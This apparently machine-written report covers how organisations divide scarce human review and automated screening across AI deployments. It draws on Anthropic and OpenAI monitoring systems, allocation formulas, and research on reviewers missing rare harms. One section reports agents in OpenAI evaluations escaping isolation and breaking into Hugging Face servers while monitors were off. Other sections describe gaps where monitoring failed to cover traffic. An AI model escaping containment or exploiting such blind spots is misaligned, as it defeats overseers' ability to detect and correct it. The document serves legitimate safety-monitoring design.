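# Allocating limited human review and automated monitoring across AI deployments to catch rare harms

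## Why a monitor has to choose where to look

Organisations that build, buy or regulate AI systems monitor them in use to find and act on harmful outputs. One developer may run the same model behind a customer-service product, a public chat service and a coding tool. A bank may run a dozen assistants from several suppliers, and a regulator may be responsible for hundreds. None of them can read more than a small fraction of the output closely, and the worst outputs are rare. Each therefore has to divide a fixed amount of attention among systems without knowing which most needs it. Few tests on AI systems have been published, so much of the useful evidence comes from public health agencies and workplace inspectorates, which have faced the same problem for much longer.

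A *deployment* is one AI system in one setting that someone can monitor separately. It may be a product, a customer's application, or an internal agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line). The same model in two settings counts as two deployments because the users, tasks and permissions differ. A *transcript* is the record of one conversation or one agent run. It includes the messages on both sides and, for an agent, the tool calls and often the written reasoning. A *review* is one close examination of one transcript by a person or an expensive automated investigator. The *monitor* is whoever or whatever examines outputs for harm, and its *capacity* is the number of reviews it can make in a period. A deployment's *harm rate* is the share of its transcripts that contain the harm sought.

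Models still need monitoring after pre-release testing. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, argues that some unanticipated failures arise only once a model meets the full range of real use. OpenAI's later *How we measure alignment* describes the limits of such monitoring. The findings depend on the workloads the models encounter and the failures the monitors can detect. A rare failure may take prolonged observation to find, and what OpenAI learns from its own researchers' use of a model may not carry over to other settings. A month with no detected failures in a chat product is therefore weak evidence about a coding agent, and if the harm is rare enough, it is also weak evidence about the chat product.

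### Cheap screening, scarce review

Engineering has made automated screening cheap enough to run on nearly everything. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once used a classifier (a model that scores text for signs of harm) that read both sides of each exchange. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, this raised computing costs by 50%. To reduce that expense, the company built a cascade in which a light classifier screens every exchange and passes only what it flags to a more accurate and more expensive one. The light classifier can raise many false alarms because each now leads to a second check instead of a refusal for the user. Google DeepMind has described much the same design, according to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. Both companies start with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's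 internal activations, and use a full language model only afterwards.

Self-assessment, which Anthropic made public in October 2026, saves money in a different way. In the procedure described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the system appends a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and the same model returns a compact assessment of the conversation. The assessment states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. The system flags conversations but does not block anything. Because the conversation is still in the model's working memory, the only extra work is processing the instruction and producing a few words of output. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*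 (2026), this adds under 2% to computation on production traffic, compared with almost a quarter for some arrangements in which a separate safety model rereads everything. The system has run on a large portion of Claude's traffic since June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure how far two automated methods agree, so they exclude any harm that both miss.

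Even a false-positive rate of 1% leaves a lot to read when the harm is rare. Suppose a deployment produces a million conversations a week, 1 in 2,000 is harmful, and the published percentages hold for it. Screening then flags 390 of the 500 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 27 is genuine. A person or a more expensive model has to read the flagged conversations to find out which are harmful. A team that can manage 1,000 reviews a week gets through about a tenth of the flags from this single deployment. The priority score helps the team decide which to open first, but most still go unreviewed. The scarce resource is therefore close examination, which means reading a long history, checking it against other records and judging whether anything went wrong.

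Anthropic handles the volume of flags partly by grouping them. 凤凰网 reports that the system sorts flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. Grouping helps because misuse tends to cluster. In one investigation, the company traced more than 100,000 serious violations to a single customer of its API, the programming interface through which businesses build their own applications on Claude. However, flag counts are an unreliable way to compare deployments. In a test of four model sizes, self-assessment caught about 16% of violations on the smallest model and 96% on the largest, at the same false-positive rate. A deployment with a smaller model may therefore show fewer flags simply because its screening misses more violations.

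### How OpenAI spends its effort

OpenAI published a description of its own internal system on 29 October 2026. The system's purpose is to find misalignment, meaning conduct by a model that departs from what the company intends. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI and the Indian business outlet NDTV Profit both set out its four layers, which start cheap and grow more expensive:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI has tuned to catch as many cases as possible at the price of false alarms.
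- Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, its reasoning and its use of tools.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent, which can read everything the monitored agent has done and run code in isolation to reconstruct the case. There are two versions of it, one for security incidents that may need intervention and one for behaviour worth studying.
- Layer 3 applies to sensitive workloads only. It compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before an alert goes to a person.

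OpenAI also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag, because it is still evaluating whether the probes catch unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. This adds 50,000 transcripts for every million unflagged ones, which a language model can read but a team of people could not. That is presumably why the random sample goes to Layer 1 rather than a higher layer.

OpenAI scrutinizes some workloads more closely than others. Traffic from frontier reinforcement learning, in which the newest models train by trial and reward, and from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, skips the probes and goes straight to the language model. NDTV Profit reports that checks on both run at the end of every turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more, and that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. These two workloads and evaluations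 also get the comparison with outside records. In other workloads, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly.

Human attention is the most tightly rationed resource. Where paging is on, a high-priority alert usually reaches the security and training teams within 15 minutes, but false alarms make it impractical to page people around the clock for everything. According to Diario TI, only frontier training can page someone at any hour. Other traffic gets a human response during working hours, and paging is off altogether for internal Codex traffic, even though automated review of that traffic is intensive. A workload can therefore have high priority for automated review but low priority for human attention. OpenAI set these priorities by type of workload, before and independently of any count of incidents in each. Outsiders cannot tell whether they direct effort to where the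 harm is, because the company's description gives no numerical detection rates.

### Coverage comes before allocation

Dividing reviews better among monitored deployments does not help catch harm in a deployment that nobody monitors. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had monitors for misaligned behaviour at the time but was not running them in those evaluations, as Diario TI reports from the company's own account. When OpenAI later replayed the episode, its current monitors raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the escape.

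The company has since widened its coverage. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, it now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where the model has tools. It also monitors most workloads of somewhat less capable models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring across most internal and external settings, and across all internal deployments that use tools. Some workloads therefore remain unmonitored, and these get no reviews under any allocation rule.

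A monitor can also review less traffic than its operator intends. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risk, spent three weeks in July and August testing the version of OpenAI's system that was in place until 21 July. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The exercise was a pilot, OpenAI could withhold information it considered confidential, and the testers did not assess later changes to the system. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

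Anthropic disclosed a longer gap in its second risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, its safeguards against biological-weapons content did not operate on the platforms where paid contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. An internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging of alerts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many of the vendors used procedures too weak to stop even a low-level malicious actor. The traffic was missing from the list of what to monitor, though anyone choosing by risk would have wanted it near the top.

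Anthropic's clean-up also shows how screening and review compare in scale. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the company ran the whole backlog of 133 million exchanges through its model Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from exercises in which testers attack the system. People read those 62, plus a sample of 30 transcripts from the exercises, for a total of 92, or about one in 1.4 million exchanges. They found no clearly worrying misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends almost entirely on the model having flagged the right exchanges. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind, still unknown to it, had become more likely.

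Records of past incidents cannot reveal gaps like these two, because a deployment with no monitoring and a deployment with no harm both have zero recorded incidents. A monitor that assigns reviews by incident count will overlook both. It has to keep a separate inventory of running deployments and check that each one's screening is switched on and its alerts are being delivered. Old transcripts make it possible to fill a gap after it is found. Anthropic could repair eleven months of missing coverage because the raw exchanges still existed and a model could reread them.

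### Deployments that the developer cannot read

Many business customers do not want their supplier to keep those raw exchanges or let its staff see them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first response was to require business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it retain their data for 30 days. In August 2026, OpenAI instead announced Private Safety Processing, which its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes. Customers' content stays on infrastructure they control, or is stored on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only they hold. Automated systems search for patterns across related interactions and, when they find one, send OpenAI only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI's staff cannot read flagged content unless the customer chooses to share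 it, for instance to appeal a decision, or the law requires an exception, as it does for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which still go to manual review.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it opened in public beta on 23 November 2026. Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* describes the scheme for security teams. The customer supplies the storage and manages the encryption. Automated monitoring looks across many requests and, when it finds something suspicious, opens a "Safety Case" that lists the kind of harm, the case's status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's own security team reads those transcripts and reports back. Anthropic gets metadata from the monitoring but cannot open the prompts or responses. The scheme excludes several kinds of work, including batch jobs, uploaded files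 and session data from agents that Anthropic hosts for customers, so a customer that has signed up may still have deployments it does not cover.

These arrangements split the capacity between the developer and its customers. The developer can spend its human reviews only on deployments it can read. In the others, the customer's employees do the reviewing, and the developer controls neither how many reviewers there are nor how well they know what to look for. The developer can see that alerts are accumulating at one customer, but it cannot open ten of them to check whether they are genuine, or have its staff read a random sample of the conversations that raised no alert. It depends heavily on customers to tell it about harm in those deployments. Each customer can see all of its own deployments but no one else's, so it is hard for the customer to judge whether three alerts a month is many.

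The same limit applies to some of OpenAI's ordinary external traffic. A version of the layered system covers tool use by its most cyber-capable models outside the company, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers, according to NDTV Profit. When it can intervene automatically, it may pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security staff. According to Diario TI, the system covers only one of the API's two main ways of sending requests, and it is bound by zero-retention commitments, which can leave it with less context.

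### Four deployments and two rules

In an invented example, a monitor can review 1,000 transcripts a week across four deployments. It has access to all four, and each produces far more than 1,000 transcripts a week. The monitor picks transcripts at random within each deployment, and a review never misses a harm. Both assumptions are simplifications. Good screening would raise the number of harms found per review in every deployment, though probably by different amounts, and the monitor would still have to decide how to divide its reviews.

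| Deployment | Setting | True harm rate | Average harms found per week if all 1,000 reviews go here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Customer service | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05 |
| B | General chat | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2 |
| C | Coding agent | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| D | New agent with web access | 1 in 500 | 2 |

The harm rate in D is 40 times the rate in A. A monitor that used all its reviews on A would find one harm every 20 weeks on average, and one that used them all on D would find two a week. A monitor that used 250 reviews on each deployment would find about 0.7 a week, nearly three quarters of them in D.

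If the monitor had the true rates in the table and its only aim were to find as many harms as possible, it would put all its reviews on D. But it doesn't have those rates, and can learn about them only from its own reviews and the reports it receives. The rates can also change, for example when a customer connects a chat product to its payment system or when a new model replaces an old one. And a harm in A may be much worse than a harm in D, a difference that counting harms doesn't capture.

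A monitor can divide its reviews by *recent incident activity* or by *risk factors*. Under the first rule, it gives most reviews to deployments where it has recently found harms or received reports of them. Under the second, it gives most reviews to deployments whose known features, such as web access or a recent launch, predict frequent or severe harm, even if nothing has gone wrong there yet.

Both rules resemble current practices. Anthropic's nightly grouping of flags follows recent activity, though by customer account and using unconfirmed flags rather than confirmed harms. OpenAI's paging priority depends on the type of workload. On the day D launches, it has no past incidents, so allocating by past incidents would send the first 1,000 reviews elsewhere, while allocating by features would send most of them to D. Changing the allocation later has a *switching cost*, which is the number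 of reviews lost while reviewers who know the customer-service product learn what normal behaviour looks like in an agent that browses the web.

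## Setting the aim and counting the reviews it takes

A monitoring team has to choose an aim before deciding where to send 1,000 reviews. The aim may be to find as many harms as possible, discover a new harm quickly, prevent damage, or measure how common harm is. Each aim leads to a different allocation across the four invented deployments: customer service (A, where 1 transcript in 20,000 is harmful), general chat (B, 1 in 5,000), a coding agent (C, 1 in 2,000) and a new agent with web access (D, 1 in 500).

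### Four aims and their formulas

Let nᵢ be the number of reviews that deployment i gets in a week and pᵢ its harm rate. The nᵢ add up to the capacity, here 1,000.

To find the most harms, a monitor should maximise the expected number of finds, Σ nᵢpᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of reviews in deployment i and pᵢ is the deployment's *yield*, the expected number of harms found per review. If each deployment's yield stays the same however many reviews it gets, all 1,000 reviews should go to D, which has the highest yield.

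Finding a new harm soonest is a different problem because the harm may start anywhere. Let qᵢ be the chance that the next new harm starts in deployment i, and rᵢ the share of transcripts it then affects. Random reviewing takes 1/rᵢ reviews on average to reach an affected transcript, so the *detection delay*, the time from the start of a harm to its discovery, averages about 1/(nᵢrᵢ) weeks. The average delay over the deployments where the harm might start is Σ qᵢ/(nᵢrᵢ), which is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to √(qᵢ/rᵢ). If the harm is equally likely to start in either of two deployments, the one where it would be rarer therefore gets more reviews. If the harm is equally likely to start in any of the four and then occurs at the rates given above, A gets half the capacity and D gets 8%. The average delay is then about 19 weeks, against 27 for an equal split. Reviewing only D would never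 uncover a new harm in the other three.

To prevent the most damage, the monitor has to weight each harm it finds by how much damage finding it can prevent. Let dᵢ be the damage that one harm does in deployment i, and aᵢ the share of that damage that someone can prevent or undo once the monitor has found the harm. The monitor should then maximise Σ nᵢpᵢaᵢdᵢ. D's harm rate is 40 times A's, so A should get priority only if the preventable damage per harm, aᵢdᵢ, is more than 40 times as great there. Suppose it is 100 times as great because harms in A expose customers' bank details. All the reviews should then go to A.

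The last aim is to estimate harm rates. The estimate for one deployment is the number of harms found divided by nᵢ, and its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ. If deployment i produces a share wᵢ of all transcripts, the variance of the estimated overall rate is Σ wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ. That variance is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), which gives deployment D half the reviews if all four deployments have equal traffic.

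| Aim | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most harms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Find a new harm soonest (equally likely to start anywhere) | 507 | 253 | 160 | 80 |
| Prevent the most damage (harms in A 100 times as costly) | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate the overall harm rate (equal traffic) | 80 | 160 | 253 | 507 |

Measuring each deployment's rate separately takes far more reviews than measuring the overall rate. The relative error of an estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of finds, so ten finds give a standard error of about a third of the estimate. Getting ten finds takes 5,000 reviews in D and 200,000 in A. At 1,000 reviews a week, the reviews in A would take almost four years.

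Traffic also affects how much harm occurs before discovery. If a deployment produces V transcripts a week and the monitor reads n of them at random, each harm has an n/V chance of being reviewed. On average, V/n harms will have happened by the time the monitor finds the first one, whatever the harm rate. With 100,000 transcripts and 250 reviews a week, that is 400 harms. They would take two weeks to occur in D and about 80 weeks in A, but the number of people affected would be the same. To limit the harm done before discovery, the monitor should therefore give more reviews to deployments with heavy traffic and severe harms, even if their harm rates are low.

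### What a review is worth

The formula for preventing damage has a close relative in work on AI answers. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, consider an assistant that produces more answers than people can check before users see them. They score each answer as

review value = wrongness × affordance × impact / cost.

Wrongness is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong. Affordance is how easily a reviewer could correct it from the available evidence, impact is how much the error matters, and cost is the resources the review takes. Affordance is high for a wrong figure that a reviewer can replace from the table beside it. It is low for an answer that overstates the scope of a finding, because a reviewer may be able to tell from the evidence that something is wrong but not how to reword it.

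To test the score, Park and colleagues built a set of 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were correct, and the other half contained planted errors. The review budget was 20%, or 144 answers. Ranking answers by estimated wrongness alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking them by review value left 60.0%.

That near-tie was almost inevitable, because even a perfect queue of 144 reviews leaves 60% of the 360 wrong answers unread, and both queues consisted almost entirely of wrong answers. The queues differed in which wrong answers they contained. The researchers counted an error as removed only if it was in the queue and the evidence supplied a definite correction. On that measure, the wrongness queue corrected about 43 answers and left 88.1% of the errors, while the review-value queue corrected about 102 and left 71.6%.

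Review-value ranking caught nearly all the altered numbers but none of the overstated scopes. When Park and colleagues weighted the errors by impact, it left 67% of the total unreviewed, compared with 55% for ranking by wrongness. This happened because an altered number had an affordance of 1 and an impact of 1, for a product of 1, while a conclusion that contradicted the evidence had an impact of 3 but an affordance of only 0.2, for a product of 0.6. Anyone monitoring for rare and severe harms should be wary of this. Their measure gave no credit for withholding an answer or passing it to someone senior, yet stopping an agent or warning the people affected may be the most valuable response to a severe find.

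The experiment also can't show how much a real review team would gain. Park and colleagues set the affordance and impact scores by hand for each type of error, and the types with high affordance were largely those the test's rules treated as correctable. When they raised the affordance scores by a fixed amount, the advantage disappeared (88.8% of wrong answers remained, against 88.1%). No person corrected any errors, every review required the same resources, and half the answers were wrong. Using review value still left fewer errors uncorrected when the researchers repeated the comparison with fewer wrong answers, but the lowest error rate they tried was 5%, 25 times the harm rate in D.

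The structure of the formula, including its last term, carries over to deployments. Counting capacity in reviews hides differences in how long reviews take. An agent's run with hundreds of tool calls may take an hour to read, and a short chat may take two minutes. D has four times C's harm rate, so if a review in D takes more than four times as long as one in C, reviewers will find more harms per hour in C.

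### The chance of finding anything

If a share p of transcripts is harmful, one random review has a chance of 1 − p of finding nothing. The chance that n independent reviews all find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one find is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An equal split of 250 reviews to each of the four deployments yields 0.69 finds a week on average, and in about half of all weeks it finds nothing. Even in D, which has by far the highest harm rate, 250 reviews find nothing 61% of the time.

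The formula can also be turned round to give the number of reviews needed for a chosen chance of at least one find.

| Harm rate | Reviews for a 50% chance | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 (D) | 350 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 2,000 (C) | 1,400 | 6,000 | 9,200 |
| 1 in 5,000 (B) | 3,500 | 15,000 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 (A) | 14,000 | 60,000 | 92,000 |

A team that spent its whole capacity on A would need 60 weeks to reach a 95% chance of a single find.

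Common failures take far fewer reviews to detect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question AI company staff about work that AI has largely written, to check that somebody understands it. If a quarter of such projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same assurance takes 90 audits, and Bodkin and colleagues conclude that at such rates auditors need to look for signs of risk as well as choosing at random. At 1 in 500, the rate in D, 17 audits would have about a 3% chance of finding one. A quarterly sample of a few dozen cases can therefore be good for checking whether staff follow a procedure but almost useless for finding rare harms.

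The same formula gives an upper limit on the harm rate when n reviews have found no harm. If the harm rate is p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this probability is below 0.05 when np is more than about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. The upper 95% confidence limit on the harm rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

After 250 clean reviews, the upper limit on the rate is 1.2%, or about 1 in 83. That is six times the true rate in D and 240 times the true rate in A, so these reviews are too few to distinguish the two deployments. Showing with the same confidence that A's rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean reviews.

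These calculations assume that the monitor draws transcripts at random from the whole deployment. Reading many transcripts from a few accounts is less informative when harm is concentrated in a few accounts. If 1 account in 100 is responsible for all the harm, a monitor that picks ten accounts and reads 25 transcripts from each will miss the harmful account about 90% of the time, because its 250 reviews cover only ten accounts.

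### What screening changes

Few monitors would read 60,000 transcripts at random if they could screen transcripts first. Suppose B produces a million transcripts a week, 200 of them harmful, and a screen flags 80% of the harmful ones (its *recall*) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). These rates are close to those Anthropic has published for self-assessment.

The screen flags 160 harmful transcripts and about 10,000 harmless ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful, is about 1.6%, almost 80 times the harm rate in the unscreened traffic. A team that reads 1,000 flagged transcripts can expect to find about 16 harms, compared with 0.2 in 1,000 random transcripts. For a 95% chance of finding at least one harm, it needs to read about 190 flagged transcripts instead of 15,000 random ones.

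The 40 harms that the screen misses become harder to find. They are spread across about 990,000 unflagged transcripts, a rate of about 1 in 25,000, so reviewers would have to read about 74,000 of these transcripts at random for a 95% chance of finding even one. If the missed harms have something in common, such as a language the screen handles badly, a team that reads only flagged transcripts could work for years without discovering the pattern.

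Screening can also make it worth dividing the reviews among several deployments, even when the only aim is to find as many harms as possible. With the same screen in all four deployments, precision is about 14% in D, 4% in C, 1.6% in B and 0.4% in A, so the team still starts with D. But if D produces only 50,000 transcripts a week, the screen flags about 580 of them. After reading those, the team can expect to find more harms by using its remaining 420 reviews on flags from C than on D's unflagged transcripts.

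### How capacity limits false alarms

Because nearly all transcripts are harmless, the number of false alarms is roughly the false-positive rate times the number of transcripts. A team that wants to read every flag therefore has to keep the false-positive rate below roughly the number of reviews it can do divided by the number of transcripts. For 1,000 reviews and a million transcripts, the limit is 0.1%.

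The team can get below that limit by raising the score at which the screen flags a transcript. This also lowers recall, but it is usually worthwhile. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts false positives from 1% to 0.09% and recall from 80% to 40%. The screen then flags about 980 transcripts, of which 80 are harmful, and the team can read them all. If the team kept the old threshold and read 1,000 flags at random, it would find about 16 harms. The stricter threshold therefore finds more harms as long as its recall stays above 8%. Reading flags from the highest score down has much the same effect, and the team doesn't have to choose a threshold in advance.

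For this reason, the useful figure for a screen is its recall at a false-positive rate the team can handle. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, score monitors of AI agents this way because whoever runs an agent can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small part of its harmless traffic. They avoid the F1 score, a common measure that averages precision and recall, because it depends on the share of harmful examples in the test. On a test set in which half the transcripts are harmful, the screen in the example above has a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 0.88, but its F1 score falls to 0.03 on B's real traffic.

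That benchmark allows a false positive rate of up to 10%. On a million harmless transcripts, that could mean 100,000 false alarms, which would take the team in the example 100 weeks to read. A monitor that does well at 10% may do badly at 0.1%, so a team choosing between monitors needs to know how each performs at the team's own limit. Measuring this takes many harmless transcripts, because at a rate of 0.1%, a test with 1,000 of them produces one false alarm on average.

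### Reviewers miss rare harms

All the figures so far assume that a reviewer who opens a harmful transcript recognises the harm. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Most of the evidence for it comes from searches of images.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) made the effect widely known with *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. They asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 1 in 10 did, and 30% when 1 in 100 did. More practice did not solve the problem, as observers missed 41% over 4,000 trials at 1 in 100. When common and rare kinds of target appeared in the same session, observers missed 11% of the most common kind and 52% of the rarest. This last result is worrying for a team whose queue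 contains many minor violations and very few serious ones.

Experienced professionals show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms into the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Half of the added mammograms showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1% of all cases in the clinic showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, with cancer in half of the images, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The settings differed in more than prevalence, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and no patient depended on them, but Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful,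 if anything.

Rates below 1% are closer to the ones that matter here, but fewer studies have examined them. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a smartphone game in which players search luggage at an airport. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players have less reason to be careful than paid reviewers do, but *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that trained airport staff miss rare targets too.

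*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Researchers also disagree about what causes the effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people searching for rare targets demand more evidence before they report one. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be overstated. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people by Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), offers a different explanation. The cause matters because breaks and shorter shifts may help a reviewer whose attention drifts, but they will do little for one who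 has come to expect every transcript to be harmless.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when observers learned after every image whether they had been right. Transcript reviewers seldom get such immediate feedback, which may protect them somewhat. But the same paper describes the opposite shift in tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback. As clear cases become rarer, people begin to count milder ones. Judging whether a conversation is harmful is at least as much like sorting as like searching a picture. A team that shifted this way could keep reporting a steady harm rate while the deployment became safer.

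Evidence on people who supervise AI agents is sparse, but it suggests that they miss harms. In *Looks Fine to Me (2026)*, participants checked an agent's work, which sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign of failure. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects directly after a task that had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. Participants were often highly confident after missing a defect, so a monitor cannot use its reviewers' confidence to judge how much they miss.

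Reviewer error enters the formula in a simple way. If reviewers recognise a share s of the harmful transcripts they open (their *sensitivity*), the chance of at least one find becomes

1 − (1 − sp)ⁿ,

and the rule of three becomes 3/(sn). With a sensitivity of 70%, a 95% chance of a find in D takes about 2,140 reviews instead of 1,500. At the 27% that players managed for the rarest items in the luggage game, it takes about 5,500. Screening and reviewing errors multiply. A screen with 80% recall, followed by reviewers with 70% sensitivity, finds at most 56% of harms, even if the team reads every flag.

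Good screening may also make reviewers more sensitive, because it raises the share of harmful transcripts they see. In B, that share rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 63. If the 2005 experiment's results for pictures hold for transcripts, reviewers would still miss more than a fifth of harms at that level, and a second screen that raised the share to 1 in 10 would help further.

If their errors were independent, two reviewers with 70% sensitivity who read the same transcripts would together catch 91% of the harms in them. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI (2026)*, which concerns people who label data for training AI, points out that reviewers who all see the same low rate of harm may make the same mistakes, so adding more reviewers may not average the errors out. Even with independent errors, a transcript that one reviewer has cleared is only about 30%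 as likely to be harmful as it was before. A team that wants to find the most harms should therefore use its next review on a fresh transcript, unless the cleared one originally looked more than three times as likely to be harmful.

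## Allocating by recent incident activity

The simplest way to follow recent incidents is to count last month's and send the reviewers wherever there were most. A more careful version has four steps:

1. Choose how far back to count, with a fixed window or by giving older results less weight.
2. Divide the harms that reviewers found in each deployment by the number of reviews, and the harms that users reported by the number of transcripts.
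3. Pull rates that rest on few reviews towards the average for all deployments.
4. Divide the next period's reviews according to the resulting estimates.

### Why raw counts mislead

Incident counts rise with traffic. In the earlier example, the general chat service (B) has a million transcripts and 200 harms a week, while the new agent (D) has 50,000 transcripts and 100 harms. If users report the same share of harms in each, B generates twice as many reports, although a random review in D is ten times as likely to find a harm.

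Incident counts also depend on how often people report harms. Suppose customer service (A) and D each produce 100,000 transcripts a week, with 5 harms in A and 200 in D. A's customers notice a wrong refund and report two in five harms. D's users seldom see the step where the agent went wrong, and report one in a hundred. Both deployments then show two reports a week. Workplace inspectors face the same problem. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, when the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chooses workplaces by injury rate alone, it inspects many firms that comply fully and misses firms whose rates are low because they report inaccurately.

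Past review effort also distorts incident counts. If two deployments both have a harm rate of 1 in 500, but one gets 900 reviews a week and the other gets 100, reviewers will find on average 1.8 harms a week in the first and 0.2 in the second.

Dividing by the number of reviews removes this last distortion, and dividing reports by the number of transcripts removes the effect of traffic. Neither corrects for reporting habits, so a monitor should keep the two rates separate and treat reports mainly as reasons to investigate. It should also count causes rather than transcripts. Anthropic traced 100,000 violations to one customer, and counting them as independent findings instead of one problem would make every other deployment's record look negligible.

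When reviewers read flagged transcripts from the highest score down, the average number of finds per review tends to overstate what the next review will find. *Tracking the dynamics and allocating tests for COVID-19 in real-time* addresses a similar problem in dividing disease tests between regions, using French data. It multiplies the share of each region's tests that are positive by a measure of how fast positives grow as testing grows, which gives the number of positives to expect from a few more tests. Monitoring teams can get a rough equivalent by counting the finds in the last hundred flags they reviewed in each deployment.

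### How far back to count

A fixed window of eight weeks is easy to explain, but a harm's weight drops from full to zero the day it leaves the window. Exponential decay avoids this sudden drop. Each week, the monitor multiplies its old totals of harms and reviews by a weight w between 0 and 1, then adds that week's counts. At a steady 250 reviews a week, the effective sample settles at 250/(1 − w). With w = 0.9, that is 2,500 reviews, and a result loses half its weight in six to seven weeks.

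An allocation rule needs a longer memory when harms are rarer. Hu, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Resources Allocation CUSUM for Binomial Count Data Monitoring*, simulated COVID-19 testing in 39 counties and counted each day's results 0.3 times as much as the next day's. Each county got about 100 tests a day and 1% of people were infected, so the memory held about 1.4 positives per county. At 250 reviews a week, the expected number of harms found reaches 1.4 after about three weeks in D and more than two years in A.

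Hu and colleagues also tried other weights and found that a longer memory sped up detection of small rises but made almost no difference for large ones. When one county's rate rose from 1% to 2.5%, the average detection delay was 9.4 days with a weight of 0.01, 7.9 days with 0.3 and 7.3 days with 0.6. When the rate rose to 5%, the delay was 2.8 to 2.9 days at every weight.

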